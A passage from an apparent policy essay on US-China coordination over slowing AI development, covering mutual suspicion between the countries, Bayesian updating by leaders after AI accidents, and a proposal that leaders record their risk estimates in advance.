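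In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran reports. He was asking for wider access and cooperation, so the remark doesn't show whether he would accept a joint slowdown. The Chinese foreign ministry's view that there was no reason to pause is also ambiguous, because China is behind. An offer limited to systems that can rewrite their own goals would be a better test of China's willingness, because the government adviser Gao Wen has said he would accept restrictions on those systems.

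Some Chinese experts saw both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals as attempts to contain China. If they would interpret any American action as containment, no action can be evidence of it. Kahneman and Renshon describe the same habit among political activists in the Middle East, who attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to circumstances. In another experiment they cite, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers presented it as Palestinian. The Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to widen the American lead. An American who dismissed Xi's offers of cooperation as propaganda and treated his refusals as proof of a race would be making the same mistake, with less justification.

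Chinese warnings about losing control became more prominent in the autumn, after the accidents at American companies. Outsiders know too little about accidents in Chinese laboratories to judge whether Chinese officials have also raised their estimates of the risk from China's own systems.

### A leader who thinks the risk is tiny

A leader who sincerely believes the danger is negligible can pass every test without changing policy. Such a leader has no reason to accept the drawbacks of a joint slowdown, and may correctly raise their estimate of the risk after each accident but start from one so low that the increase makes no practical difference.

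In the earlier example of a government learning from break-ins, each break-in was four times as likely if the safeguards were unreliable. Suppose a leader initially puts the chance that they are unreliable at 1 in 10,000. One break-in raises it to about 1 in 2,500 and a second to about 1 in 625. If each is independent evidence, it takes seven to raise the chance above one half, compared with two in the earlier example.

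These tests show whether someone reasons consistently, but not whether their starting estimate of the risk was sensible. Yann LeCun knows the technology well and holds a very low estimate, so a low estimate alone doesn't prove bias. But median estimates in surveys of AI specialists are several hundred times higher, and a leader who shares LeCun's view should be able to explain why most specialists are so far wrong.

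Leaders could make it easier to judge whether their discount is biased by recording their risk estimate in advance, along with the kinds of accident that would change it. They could keep the record private if they feared a rival would exploit it. Without a record, an outsider cannot tell whether a leader who keeps the same policy after an accident has made a small, correct adjustment to the estimate or none at all.
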